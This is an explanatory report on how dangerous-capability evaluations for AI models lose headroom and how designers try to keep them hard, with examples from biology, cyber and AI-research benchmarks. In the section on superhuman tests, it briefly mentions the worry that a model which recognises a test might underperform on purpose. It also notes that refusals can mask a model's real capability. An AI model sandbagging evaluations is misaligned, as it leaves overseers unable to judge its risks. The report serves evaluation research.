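# Designing dangerous capability evaluations that stay hard as AI models improve

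## What does it mean for a dangerous capability test to have headroom?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. Their results inform decisions about whether a developer may release a model, and with what protections, whereas an ordinary benchmark ranks models by skill. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a barrier that now keeps a particular actor from causing a particular harm. For example, someone who learns about uranium enrichment from a model still needs centrifuges. The same model may help a well-equipped laboratory a good deal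 and a lone amateur hardly at all, so a score means little unless evaluators specify which actor they have in mind.

Developers run most of these tests themselves, usually before release, and publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model the company offers only to vetted users, describes tests done mostly in-house, with outside help. The biosecurity group SecureBio helped build the virology tests, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics worked on tests of biological sequence design. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined whether the model speeds up AI research. Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can finish unaided.

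A test score has consequences because of the developer's safety framework, a published policy that sets capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that must trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have such policies, and testing plays a similar role in each, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Developers start with the evidence that is easiest to gather. If a new model is plainly weaker than one already judged safe, they may stop there. If not, they test for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks to an attack. If the model has those skills, they may simulate a long stretch of the attack with human participants and harmless substitutes.

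OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests. These are scores, fixed in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. An internal advisory group weighs the test results with other evidence rather than relying on any single score. It can ask for deeper work, such as expert probing or laboratory studies, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

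Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- CB-2: the model can substitute for the scarce, world-leading experts whose rarity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of that kind.

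OpenAI applies two levels to biology and chemistry, to cybersecurity and to AI self-improvement:

- High: the model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have adequate safeguards before release.
- Critical: the model opens a new kind of route to severe harm, one with no ready precedent. Safeguards must then cover development as well, and the company must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

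In biology, the High threshold is close to CB-1. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human involved. Developers also revise these thresholds. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The April 2025 version was still in use in late October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). A revision can therefore bring a threshold closer to an unchanged model's capabilities or move it further away.

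### Room to measure

Measurement headroom is the gap between current scores and the highest score a test can register. A test is saturated when models score so close to its practical maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Losing headroom matters well before any model reaches 100%.

Suppose a test has 200 questions. An older model answers 96% of them correctly and its successor 98%. The successor's odds of a right answer have doubled, from 24 to 1 to 49 to 1, which is a real improvement if it is not luck. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the difference between two independent scores, the two variances add:

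√(0.96 × 0.04/200 + 0.98 × 0.02/200) ≈ 0.017

The gap of 0.02 is about 1.2 standard errors, which chance produces often. If both models took a harder test of the same length, on which the older one scored 50%, doubling the odds of a correct answer would raise the successor's score to 67%. The standard error would be larger, about 0.049, but the gap would be 0.17, or about 3.5 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. For the gap to reach two standard errors, the easy test would need about 580 questions and the hard one about 65.

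Because both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question wastes less information, but near the ceiling this helps only a little. The older model missed eight questions and the newer one four. In the most favourable case, the newer model's four misses are all among the older model's eight, and the comparison rests on the other four questions. Even if the models were equally capable, four such differences would all favour the same model one time in eight. And if the answer key is wrong on four of the 200 questions, 98% is the practical maximum and the newer model has already reached it.

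### Room to decide

A test can distinguish well between models and still be useless to the people who must decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Decision headroom is the gap between current scores and the score that would count as evidence of crossing it. Anthropic's September 2026 results for Mythos 5.1 show how far decision headroom can differ from a test's room to distinguish between models. For each automated test relevant to CB-1, the company had named a score it would consider notable. Reaching that score is a warning, but it falls short of proving that the model has crossed the threshold.

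| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Warning mark | Room below the maximum | Room below the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58 | 0.221 | 0.42 | None |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.19 | None |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.13 | None |
| DNA-order screening test | 1 of 10 targets | 10 of 10 targets | 9 targets | 9 targets |

The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images, has plenty of measurement headroom but no decision headroom. Its threshold is the average score of human experts, which the model has already more than doubled. If a later model scored 0.70, the test would show the improvement, but this wouldn't change a decision based on whether the model passed the threshold. The ranking of models in this range is also unreliable. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, swapped places when Anthropic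 updated the way it runs the test.

Headroom is useful only if a test measures the right thing. The screening test, which measures whether a model could get around the checks that gene-synthesis companies make on orders, has both kinds of headroom. Anthropic still plans to retire it because it increasingly doubts that a good score is much evidence that the resulting designs would work.

A model can also reach a test's maximum score before evaluators can decide whether it has crossed a danger threshold. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). That left no measurement headroom. But the Critical level depends largely on exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so ExploitBench could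 not measure the remaining distance to that threshold. OpenAI built a new internal test from recently disclosed flaws, partly out of concern about contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Developers can use these scores to rule out danger, by arguing from a failed test that a model is not dangerous, or to rule it in, by arguing from a passed test that it is. Safety frameworks have mostly relied on ruling out, and human expert performance has been a natural threshold. The Frontier Model Forum explains that if a novice working with the model performs well below an expert on a key task, developers can take that as evidence that the task is still a bottleneck. This argument depends on the risk staying acceptable until performance nears expert level, and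 it no longer works once models outperform experts.

It also assumes that the testers saw the model at its best. Elicitation is the combination of prompts, tools, computing budget and training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an example from an earlier generation of models. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one benchmark's examples of a common class of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. OpenAI also treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound in its framework.

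Refusals cause a similar problem, since a model that declines to answer a dangerous question scores the same as one that does not know the answer. Testers therefore often measure the underlying ability with a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse. Anthropic took several of its Mythos 5.1 results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and found that even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

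Ruling in has a different weakness, which the researcher Luca Righetti described in 2024. When a model passes a test, critics can still argue that the result doesn't show the model is dangerous. For example, if an AI company's model does well on a biology quiz, critics can reply that the quiz tests facts anyone could look up. Experts then write harder questions that resist an internet search, and the model matches doctoral students who had an hour for each question and could consult anything online, which is roughly the result the UK institute had reported by then. Critics reply that knowing things is not the same as making laboratory procedures work. In a further test, models have to diagnose failed procedures. Models did much worse than trained researchers on this test at the time, so the company is reassured and releases its model. When a later model passes that test too, critics can still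 say that a beginner would not know what to ask, or would lack the hand skills to act on the answer.

At every step, failing the test suggests that the model is probably safe, but passing it leaves open whether the model is dangerous, so the developer has to write a harder test. Righetti worried that if progress is fast, models might match experts on every existing test as soon as 2025 or 2026, while the people in charge still found the evidence too thin to justify expensive measures such as a pause. No test would then be ready to convince them if the model really were dangerous.

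Righetti proposed deciding now what result would justify costly action, then designing a test that could produce it. The example was a large randomised trial in which non-experts attempt a complete but relatively harmless laboratory project over perhaps three months, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Righetti conceded that such a trial might be impractical, and that people would argue over who counts as a non-expert and whether a 5% success rate should alarm anyone. If both groups did well, the trial would show that the model added little danger, but it would still be worrying that non-experts could complete the project with only the internet.

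Barnett and Thiergart treat a pass as the solid result and a failure as the doubtful one. This doesn't contradict Righetti, because they are talking about different inferences. A pass proves that the model can do the task, but not that a person with the model can do the harm. A failure is reassuring only if the task is much easier than the harm and the elicitation was good. The gap between task and harm is narrower in cybersecurity, where a whole operation can take place online and a test can use real software, than in biology, where turning a good answer into a weapon still takes physical materials and laboratory work.

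Developers have partly avoided Righetti's trap by acting when they can no longer rule a threshold out. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but applies the corresponding protections. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026 when it could not rule out the Critical level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Some weeks later, it concluded that the model had reached that level. This kind of precaution is fairly easy to sustain when it means content filters and access checks. It is much harder when the prescribed response is to stop development, and a test with decision headroom would be most useful in that case.

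### Ways to make the room last

Test designers have tried five main strategies. They can set questions above the level of the best human experts, so that a model that equals an expert can still score higher. They can keep a held-out set of private questions, so that the questions cannot enter training data. They can ask for open answers and grade them against a written list of criteria (a rubric), so that a model cannot pick the right option from a list. They can set long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to plan and carry out many steps by itself, on work that might take a skilled person hours or days. They can also regularly replace old material as models master it. Alongside these strategies, uplift trials compare what people achieve on a task with and without a model's help, which is closer to what a threshold like CB-1 is about.

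## How fast do these tests run out of room, and why?

Tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026). Three public benchmarks and one developer's internal tests show how this happened to tests of dangerous capabilities. The earliest scores below are from 2024, for models now long out of date.

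### Four sets of tests that models overtook

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The project cost over $200,000. The questions test knowledge close to hazardous material, but not the material itself, to avoid publishing anything sensitive. The biology questions left little room for improvement from the start. In March 2024, Yi-34B, a mid-sized model that anyone could download, answered 76% of them correctly. Guessing gives 25%, so the model had already covered two thirds of the distance from chance to a perfect score. It scored 46% on the cybersecurity questions.

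WMDP could only help to rule danger out because, as Li and colleagues acknowledged, a model that knows the facts may still be unable to combine them into a working plan. Once ordinary models scored well on the biology questions, those questions could no longer help with this. The test is still useful for research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. Unlearning aims to lower the score, so a model that starts with a high score leaves more room to measure progress. Li and colleagues' method cut Yi-34B's biology score from 76% to 31%, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses a later version of WMDP, with about 3,670 questions, for the same purpose.

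LAB-Bench, released in July 2024, tests everyday biology research skills such as finding facts in papers, reading figures, searching databases and spotting the mistake in a lab protocol. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the protocol questions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. That same year, OpenAI wrote its own version of the protocol questions without answer options. By 2026, models were close to the maximum score or above human level on several parts of LAB-Bench, though the database questions remained difficult. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor that mostly drops the answer options and often makes models find or open the source material themselves. The models tested scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than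 on the original.

Cybench contains 40 exercises from hacking competitions, in which teams break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) rated each exercise by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the exercises. Without hints, no model solved an exercise that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The hardest exercise had taken 136 times as long, and Zhang and colleagues expected the benchmark to stay relevant for years.

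The co-founder of the security company Armadin told Axios that by the last quarter of 2025 the company had concluded that public hacking benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". With additional training and human expertise, its agents had surpassed every one of them within four weeks. Armadin sells AI security testing and has an interest in calling older tests obsolete, but government testers saw the same saturation on their private tasks a few months later. In June 2026 Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released a new benchmark built around the steps of real attacks.

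Anthropic's internal tests of a model's ability to do AI research by itself were hard enough to be useful until early 2026. Earlier models had done badly enough on them for Anthropic to rule out that they had reached its threshold at the time, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached the top of the tests. Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could do this, and relied on their answer, which was no. In July, the commentator Zvi complained in *Claude Opus 5*, a review of a later model's system card, that the autonomy tests were still "fully saturated", that Anthropic was relying on "vibes", and that nobody seemed to be fixing this. Anthropic did have some other evidence, since it compared Opus 5 with models it had already assessed and placed it on an index of benchmark results.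 But such an index can also run out of room if nobody adds harder benchmarks.

### Why scores rise so quickly

Some of the rise comes from better models. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one on a corporate network and one on an industrial control system. Each generation did better than the one before it on the same computing budget.

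Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, added a second cause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found in 2026 that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects, which makes both well suited to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many recent gains. This is a problem for test designers because the tasks that are easiest to grade are also the ones on which developers can most easily train their models to improve.

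These models also keep improving when testers let them work for longer, which testers measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular found that models released from November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. With the larger budget, an average attempt cost only about $10.

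A test can lose room when an existing model is given more tokens. Lyptus Research, a group that measures the hacking skills of AI models, gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million. According to The Decoder, the length of task that the model completed half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus estimates that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the extra tokens increased it by as much as about ten months of progress would.

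Better elicitation is a third cause, although its effect varies between models. Zhang and colleagues gave two models a more flexible way to control the computer in Cybench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%, perhaps because the extra options made the work more complicated. Armadin's four weeks of training and expert help had a far larger effect. Testers often cannot separate elicitation from the other causes. AISI gave its agents a tool for condensing their earlier work, which they needed in order to use their larger budgets. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the tool and how much from the model.

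Wrong answer keys lower a test's practical maximum score. A developer who had set the warning mark above that maximum would keep ruling out danger, however capable models became. A score well above the maximum would suggest that the model had memorised the faulty keys. Zhang and colleagues guarded against a related problem, unsolvable exercises, by writing a working solution for every exercise in Cybench.

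### How long a new test lasts

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the life of a new test is easy to estimate:

test life = doubling time × log₂(hardest task length ÷ current time horizon)

The logarithm is the number of times today's horizon must double to reach the length of the hardest task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's most recent estimate of the doubling time, which is 3.6 months for mostly software tasks. At that rate, a test whose hardest tasks are 16 times as long as the current horizon is four doublings away and lasts about 14 months. If the designers start from today's horizon and take six months to build the test, about eight months of use remain.

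Other published estimates give longer lives. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time for hacking tasks at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, using an 80% success rate. In January, METR (2026) estimated about 131 days, or 4.3 months, for growth since 2023. For the same test, reaching 16 times the current horizon, the four figures work out as follows:

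| Estimate | Doubling time | Test life | Left after six months of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 32 months | 26 months |
| Hacking tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 19 months | 13 months |
| Software tasks, January 2026 | 4.3 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| Software tasks, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 14 months | 8 months |

Because the time needed to build a test is fixed, its useful life shrinks faster than the doubling time. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the test would last about seven months and be useful for only one. Making the tasks longer would help, but it is expensive because, at the current pace, an extra year of life requires tasks about ten times as long.

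The building time may also grow beyond six months. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. Tasks sixteen times that long would take 432 hours each, or almost 11 working weeks, and someone has to do each task to measure how long it takes. Two attempts at each of 50 such tasks would take more than 20 years of skilled work. Even if everyone worked at the same time, timing the tasks would take about 40% of the six months.

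The formula assumes steady growth, but AISI's own test suite ran out of room more than a year earlier than the formula predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, succeeded 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The suite's longest task takes 12 hours, which is 45 times longer, or about five and a half doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, the suite should have lasted until late 2027. But by mid-2026 Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which also beat the trend, marked the start of a faster one.

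There is also reason to expect acceleration, because AI now helps to build AI. METR spent several weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. Outsiders can't check most of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

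Another assumption is that difficulty has a single dimension, which human working time measures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, but beyond that range difficulty rose with length. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A test designer who relied on the gap between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks to keep a test hard would see models close it almost at once.

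Tasks of equal length can also differ in kind. METR's November update included work that calls for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful, although the newest models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. Everyday work is also harder for models than test tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour assignments without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, while public models reach about the same success rate on METR's tasks as long as 27 hours.

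Naam uses data of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR-style horizons greatly overstate what models can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. The first point is well supported and suggests that a test made of messy, realistic work would start with more room. The second is less certain. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour assignments. Seven months later, in October, they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones, so a realistic test would also run out of room quickly.

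Errors in the current horizon matter less than they might seem. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size adds or removes about four months in the formula. It largely cancels out if people of similar skill time the new tasks, because it affects both lengths equally.

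### Are tests that can rule out danger running out?

A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity on the forum LessWrong in 2026, argued that benchmarks are losing the ability to put an upper bound on what AI can do. Developers need such a bound to rule out dangerous capabilities. In early 2025 they could still point to long tasks that no model could do. A year later Opus 4.6 completed over 80% of METR's tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but so few tasks remained unsolved that the 95% confidence interval extended to 60 hours. A developer could not have used that result to show that the model was below a threshold of, for example, 40 hours.

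The author thought harder tests were possible but expected them to cost too much and arrive too late. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of writing the tasks. The author predicted that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. The author also saw problems with the alternatives. Uplift trials take months, outside forecasters may lack information, and the public may distrust a company's survey of its own staff. Outside auditors with access to company data seemed more promising, but people would have to trust them. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic later had this problem.

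One reply proposed testing models on problems that nobody has solved. Such a test has no answer key to leak and can measure ability beyond human level. Each problem can be used only once, because its solution may enter later training data, but several models can attempt the same batch at once. Another commenter suggested giving models real work that somebody needs done anyway, which would avoid paying people to do artificial tasks. Both ideas would keep the tests hard, but failures would be difficult to interpret, since a model might fail to solve a famous open problem and still be able to help with a weapon.

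METR's November update partly answers the post, because longer tasks let METR measure horizons beyond Opus 4.6's. But it doesn't refute the forecast for mid-2027. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass 100 hours by then. To rule out a threshold at that point, a software test written in 2026 would need many tasks that take a skilled person more than two and a half working weeks.

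## How can a test be set above the level of the best experts?

One way to keep a test hard is to make the tasks longer. Another is to ask for something that hardly anyone could do, however much time they had. Unlike an ordinary exam, a test set above the level of the best experts may have nobody to grade it who knows which answers are right.

In some fields, checking an answer takes far less skill than finding it. Anyone can see whether an attacker has taken control of a computer network, even if nobody knew beforehand how to do it. Answers in biology are harder to check. If a virologist asks why an experiment failed, the only real way to confirm the advice is to repeat the experiment, which may take weeks. Cai, a SecureBio researcher, writes in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that testing models beyond human expert level will require new tools.

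Designers have tried pooling the knowledge of many specialists, using unpublished experimental results, and setting tasks scored by measurement instead of an answer key.

### Pooling what specialists know

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from the laboratory experience of 68 virologists, according to its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Each virologist had done at least a year of graduate-level research, and the average was almost six years. They wrote more than 500 questions, which typically describe an experiment and ask what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

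People who can write such questions are scarce. For one such project, SecureBio asked question writers for information that even a trained biologist from another field would struggle to find in the literature. It paid for each question and offered $200 for each referred specialist who supplied at least five questions good enough to keep.

SecureBio measured a human baseline by giving virologists questions in the areas they considered their strongest, and they averaged 22.1%. The marking explains some of this low score. In the multiple-choice version, a question counts only if the person or model selects all the correct statements. If an expert judges each statement correctly 75% of the time and the errors are independent, they get a five-statement question fully right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵). With 90% accuracy per statement, that rises to 59%. Marking whole questions therefore widens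 the gap between people or models with fairly similar accuracy on individual statements, and it leaves more room for scores to rise before they reach the maximum.

SecureBio explains that most experts fail to match its answer key because each answer represents the agreement of several virologists, and any one of them often misses what the group would conclude. Models do better because their training text contains the scattered advice of hundreds of specialists. Pooling expert knowledge can therefore set a key above the level of any individual expert, but not above the level of the group. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it began to wonder how to measure progress where expert knowledge is no longer reliable.

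| Model | When tested | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |

The test's human baseline was out of date before SecureBio published it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist. By 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outperformed all of them, so Anthropic could not restore the test's decision headroom by choosing a higher human score as the threshold.

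VCT scores have risen by only about 14 points since o3. Mythos 5.1 is 42 points short of a perfect score, but the real room for improvement may be smaller. Anthropic's three most recent results, for Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, all lie between 55% and 59%. The models' virology skill may have plateaued, or they may be approaching the highest score that is possible in practice. If the answer key were wrong or debatable on a third of the questions, a perfect virologist would score about 67%, and most of the remaining 42 points would be unattainable. SecureBio could investigate by giving new reviewers the questions on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the key.

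SecureBio's World-Class Bio has 96 private questions on subjects that only a handful of specialists in the world know well, such as particular biological mechanisms and how far findings in one species apply to another. Models answer in free text, and a rubric lists what a good answer must and must not contain. Using such rare knowledge raises the level of the test, but it also makes the rubric harder to check, because if only five people in the world know the answer to a question, SecureBio can't easily find three independent reviewers.

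GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Bio, about nine points above GPT-5.5, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The improvement is larger compared with an earlier version of GPT-5.5, which scored 53.2% in April, and smaller compared with the older GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 63.2%, with a margin of 3.8 points, excluding questions it refused. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored lower than Sol. OpenAI first published a score of 61.6% for Astra, then corrected it to 59.2% because Astra could search the web and the comparison models could not, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

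A newer model can score lower without knowing less. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved laboratories. It has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Astra but refuses fewer questions. On another test of risky biological knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. The whole 15-point difference came from what OpenAI allowed each version to answer. On an easier test, a score far below human level would alert evaluators to such a problem. But when every recent model beats every expert, a model can underperform by 15 points and still look superhuman. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi noted that Astra's successor scored slightly lower on some biology tests, and worried that a model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose.

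### Unpublished experiments as the answer key

An experiment can settle a question that no expert could have answered beforehand. The result gives the tester an answer key that does not depend on expert opinion, and if nobody has published it, no model can have been trained on it.

Dyno Therapeutics supplies Anthropic with two tests of this kind. In one, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an undisclosed laboratory measurement. It must predict the numbers for other sequences and then design new sequences that would score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, so Anthropic can compare models with a strong human group. The people had two to three hours. Each model made eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens.

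Dyno grades predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the sequences in exactly the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than chance. For designs, the original score is the true value of the best sequence proposed. Anthropic set two marks for these scores, the 75th percentile of the human participants and the best participant's score. A model passes a mark if its average score over its attempts is higher than the mark.

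Mythos 5.1 passed the lower mark on both design and prediction. Its predictions also beat the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in the US labour market on this kind of task. The higher mark is strict because it compares a model's average attempt with the best result from 57 people, which probably includes some luck. A user who ran the model eight times could benefit from its best attempt only after identifying it, which may require laboratory measurements for a new sequence.

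Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 results objected that the human experts had an estimated 2 to 10 times the model's resources. That estimate is not exaggerated. A million tokens cost about $50 at the price the reviewers used, and specialists of this kind earn roughly $150 to $250 an hour, so two to three hours of their time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the token budget or show how scores change with it.

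Some evidence suggests that this would matter. In a second version of the task, Anthropic gave models eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, along with two million tokens and 24 hours of tool use, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every metric. Because the reports and the extra budget were added together, nobody can tell which helped more. But the improvement makes it risky to treat the standard score as the model's limit, especially when that score is so close to the best human's.

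From Mythos 5 onwards, Anthropic also reports two more scores for the task, because the original scores no longer differed much between recent models. The new scores are the median value of all the designs and the accuracy of predictions for the top 5% of sequences.

The original design score soon approaches its maximum because it counts only the best proposal. Suppose a model proposes 50 sequences and each has a 5% chance of being close to the best possible. At least one will be that good in 92% of attempts. If a better model raises the chance to 20% per sequence, that figure rises only to almost 100%, even though each sequence is four times as likely to be excellent. The median score can keep rising as the typical design improves. For predictions, ranking only the top 5% of sequences requires a model to distinguish excellent sequences from good ones, whereas ranking all of them mostly rewards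 distinguishing good from bad.

The finer metrics could still distinguish between models and left room to measure further improvement, without new experiments or new questions. Anthropic kept its predefined thresholds for notable results on the old scores, which made sense because Dyno had judged and rewarded the human participants on them. But it set no thresholds on the new metrics, so models could improve on those metrics for several generations without reaching any result that Anthropic had defined as notable.

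Dyno's other test concerns adeno-associated viruses, harmless viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy. Models receive 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell, or capsid, and estimate the probability that each will assemble properly, with only one chance to submit. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen variant that assembles receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

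No human baseline exists for this task, so Anthropic compares models with the score of ESM-2, an AI model trained on protein sequences, used without any refinement. Mythos 5.1 beat this score using only its own knowledge and reasoning. This shows that it has useful knowledge that ESM-2 lacks, but not how it compares with a scientist. In other versions of the task, Anthropic gave models ESM-2 or data to train their own program. When some of the data came from a different type of the virus and could mislead the models, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5. Anthropic calls both Dyno tasks "necessary but insufficient" indicators, since designing a sequence is an early step in a long process.

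OpenAI's Bio-Probe applies the same idea to scientific judgement. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), seven academics provided 21 private results from experiments they ran in 2025 or 2026. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supported the hypothesis. A good score would suggest that the model could help researchers choose which ideas to test, but it would need careful interpretation because scientists tend to test ideas they already believe. If the experiments supported 15 of the 21 hypotheses, a model that always predicted support would be correct 71% of the time.

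OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench has a more open-ended task, in which a model must develop a new method for a prediction problem in computational biology. The method's accuracy is checked against private results. OpenAI grades its novelty separately, and this part of the test is still limited by the grader's expertise, because a grader has to know the field well enough to recognise a new idea.

Testers can also check a model's answer by experiment, after the model has given it. In OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, a laboratory made proteins from GPT-6.2's designs and found evidence of attachment for each of the five targets tested. Nobody needed to know a correct design in advance. Experiment is the most convincing check available for biological design, but it is slow and expensive, and for dangerous capabilities testers can use it only on harmless proxy tasks.

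### Tasks with no top score

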